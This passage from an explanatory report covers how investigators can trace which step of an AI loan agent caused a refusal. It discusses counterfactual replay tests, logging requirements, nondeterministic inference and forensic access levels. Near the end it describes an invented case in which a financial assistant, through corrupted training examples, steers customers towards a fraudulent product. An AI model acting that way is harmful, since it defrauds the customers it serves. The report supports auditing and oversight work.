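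- For the *total effect with the original randomness*, it makes the later choices again with the numbers from the original run.
- For the *direct effect*, every later step keeps its original action.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter template | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit file | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Page layout | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
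| Risk flag | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the template appears to matter as much as the file, because the agent then chooses a file again and opens the clean one half the time. The average score falls to 0.5 whichever of the two steps the investigator changes. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no cut-off could separate them.

With the original randomness, a new template leads to the same file and the same flag, so its effect is zero. A new file still has an effect, because the number 0.77 makes the flag match whichever file the agent opens. The score is 1 with F-802 and 0 with the clean file, an average of 0.5.

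When the flag is kept on to measure the file's direct effect, the score is 1 with F-802 and 0.5 with the clean file, which averages 0.75. The file therefore contributed half of its effect directly and half by changing the flag. This estimate depends on an unusual combination, a clean file with the flag on. The agent would switch the flag on only one time in ten after reading a clean file, and Mahale recommends reporting that probability beside the effect.

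### Why a zero doesn't clear a step

Suppose the random number had been 0.95, so that the flag was off with F-802 and on with the clean file. The score would then be 0.5 with either file, so the total effect of the file would be zero. But if the flag stayed off, replacing F-802 with the clean file would lower the score from 0.5 to 0. The direct effect, averaged over the two files, would be 0.25 in size.

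In about one run in ten, the decisive step therefore gets zero, the same as the template. Repeating the test on these runs, even with fresh randomness, would still give zero for the file, because its two routes to the score cancel out exactly.

The cancellation is exact only when the file and the flag have equal weights, which Mahale chose as the worst case. Other weights can still be confusing. With weights of 0.4 for the file and 0.6 for the flag, opening F-802 on such a run would appear to have slightly helped the applicant, although its direct effect was to raise her risk score. An investigator who has the original random number can see what happened.

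A zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. If the flag always matched the file, letting the agent set it again would produce the same flag every time. The investigator should report how often the new choice differed from the original. If it never differed, forcing a different action would be more informative.

### Where the outcome became inevitable

Shah's method allows five kinds of change: letting the agent choose again, forcing an action, replacing a tool's result, editing the agent's history, or switching to another model. To find the responsible step, the software lets the agent choose again at each step in turn and runs the agent to the end many times. It then estimates how much less often the bad outcome occurs, with a margin of error.

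These runs use fresh randomness, so irrelevant early steps can seem important, as the template does in A-17. Shah therefore names the *latest* step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point at which a different choice could still have rescued the run. When two steps cause a failure only together, a version based on Shapley values divides the responsibility between them. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45.

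Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it selected the last step, the equivalent of the risk flag, every time. In 52 of those runs, the second step, the credit file, had the largest total effect with the original randomness. The two methods disagreed on those 52 because Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, whereas Mahale's measure identifies which step's own action made the difference.

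A bank deciding where to add a final human check would want to know about the flag, while the applicant would want to know about the file, because she can prove it isn't hers. If the only finding in a report is that "step 4 caused the refusal", neither can tell which question it answers.

### What the record has to hold

Mahale's appendix sets out what a record needs for these tests. The table condenses the first nine of its twelve requirements.

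| Item to keep | Example in A-17 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Order and type of steps, and which earlier output each one used | The flag used the credit file | To find the later steps a change could affect |
| Full input and output of every step | The text of F-802 and the agent's instructions | To restore the agent's position before a step |
| The rule that produced the outcome, with its version | The risk score formula | To score the new runs in the same way |
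| The source of every random choice | The key that produced 0.77 | To repeat the later choices with the same randomness |
| The probabilities the model chose from | 0.9 for a matching flag | To compare choices after the context changes |
| Versions of the model, software and hardware | The rented model and the chips it ran on | To reproduce the calculation |
| Each tool's effects on the outside world | The letter tool sends real letters | To avoid repeating those effects |
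| Outside data that a tool read, and when | The agency's file on 14 September | To give the replay the same facts |

The first three items let a reader reconstruct the sequence, which Mahale says most monitoring tools already allow. The reader needs the other five to replay it with a change. The three remaining requirements concern how long the bank keeps the record, who holds each part of it, and how the bank reports effects in opposite directions.

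The software should calculate each random number from the identity of the run and step. A single seed for the whole run isn't enough, because if the software takes its numbers from one list, an extra search in the replay uses one up, and every later step gets a different number than it did in the original run. According to Mahale, this method takes no extra effort to include when engineers design the system but is impossible to add afterwards.

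The probabilities take the most space to store. Suppose that after reading F-802 the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.4, "refer" 0.4 and "approve" 0.2. Sampling software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "refuse" if it is below 0.4, "refer" if it is from 0.4 to 0.8, and "approve" otherwise. If the model reads a clean file instead, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The number 0.7 then produces "approve" instead of "refer", although "refer" is equally likely in both cases.

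In this example, reusing the same number keeps the same word 60 per cent of the time. The best possible method keeps it 80 per cent of the time, but it needs both sets of probabilities. In one of Mahale's simulations with 32 possible tokens, the figures were 41 and 82 per cent. Real models choose from far more tokens. With 100,000 of them and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would take up 200 megabytes. A bank that keeps less can still run the tests, but with wider margins of error for the effects that pass through later steps.

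The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but providers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years. Mahale wants the same period for both, because otherwise an investigator in the second year would have a description of the agent but no record of what it did.

Records can be simpler when a decision follows rules. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype whose records list the policy versions, the context and the rejected alternatives. In its tests, every decision could be reproduced from its record alone. Such a record could be kept for the risk score formula in A-17, but not for the agent's choice of file.

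No provider has yet tried to meet Mahale's specification. The paper also contains a detailed plan for a test on a live system, but Mahale didn't run it because no suitable regulated system was available. The test would compare the steps that caused decisions with those that stand out in monitoring data, such as the slowest steps or those that produced the most text. It is therefore still unknown whether ordinary monitoring can identify the steps that caused a decision.

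### Why the same seed can give a different answer

Even if the bank has kept everything in the table and resends the original request to the same model with the same seed, a shared server may return a different answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this difference to rounding.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the batch size affects how its chips group the additions. The number of other users' requests in the batch can therefore slightly change the probabilities for A-17.

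Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that always selects the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

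Calculations that add the numbers in the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Later work has tried to reduce the cost:

- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that one request needing a repeatable answer could slow ten others, cutting the server's total output by 56 per cent. Their system writes quickly, checks the tokens with a fixed calculation and rewrites any that differ. It does this only for requests that need it, such as audits.
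- *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) control how the server groups requests instead of requiring the same result at every batch size.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, fix only the few settings that depend on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes.

Xin and colleagues also found that changing only the load on an ordinary server changed the final answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 per cent. That is a small share, but a decision as close to the threshold as A-17 could also change.

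*Vosti* (2026) adds that holding the calculations fixed isn't enough if the server's scheduling or stored intermediate results change their inputs. A different chip or software version can also change the result, so the record has to identify the chip and software version.

Much of a replay can be done without running the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each response with a hash of the request and returns it when the same request recurs. The bank could rebuild A-17 this way up to the step it wants to change. If it then replaces F-802 with the clean file, the next request has no stored response, so the model has to run. *NovaFabric* also replays stored responses, but it doesn't guarantee that a model on someone else's server will repeat its output exactly, and its support for changing a step is still experimental.

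### Testing the replay first

Before changing anything in A-17, the bank should replay it and compare the result with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show why in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one with the original seed. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could cause a difference.

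The restored copies had the same hashes as the saved states and always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states didn't include the software's position in its list of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference.

Comparing several replays with one another would have missed the fault. So would comparing only the final results, which never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim about the cause of an agent's behaviour to include a measured rate of agreement between the replay and the original run. They found no such rate reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. Shah also calls for one but gives no figure.

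If exact repetition is impossible, the bank can compare refusal rates over many runs, as in the test of the June note. It also has to know how much the rate varies when nothing is changed. If the agent refuses the loan in 17 to 19 of every 20 unchanged runs, a fall to 16 after the bank changes a step would be weak evidence that the step mattered. Averaging over runs can estimate the total effect with fresh randomness, but measuring the effect with the original randomness requires everything except the changed step and its consequences to stay the same.

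### What investigators can reconstruct

Few investigators have access to everything in Mahale's specification. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes what is possible at three levels of access. The table applies these levels to an A-17 agent that uses a rented language model.

| Investigator | Can collect | Can try to establish |
|---|---|---|
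| The model's developer (white-box) | The model's parameters, its training data and its own logs | Whether training or tampering explains the behaviour |
| The bank (grey-box) | Instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and its own logs | Which document or instruction led to the refusal, by matching logs and replaying the parts it controls |
| An outside regulator (black-box) | Inputs, outputs and timing, plus whatever the companies disclose | Whether the behaviour recurs, but seldom why |

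Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant steers customers towards a fraudulent product. The developer links the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the harm was systematic, but then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

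They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The model's internal activity may last less than a second, and the exact text the model read is usually lost after the request unless someone logged it. Documents and agent memories last longer but change, while parameters and training data are the most stable. An investigator should collect the most short-lived evidence first. But the bank can capture the short-lived material only if it set up logging beforehand, and the lasting material belongs to the developer.

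Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect confidence to fall as access narrows, and describe their process as a preliminary framework that nobody has tested on a set of real investigations. Wider access doesn't always help identify which step caused a decision. The developer has the model's parameters but may not have the documents the agent read, whereas a bank with a full record can change the credit file and rerun the agent without access to the model's internals.

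The bank can do this only while the developer still offers the same model. METR's investigators faced the same limit at OpenAI. A version number in A-17's record wouldn't keep the model available, so the bank's contract should require the developer to do that for as long as an applicant can contest a refusal.
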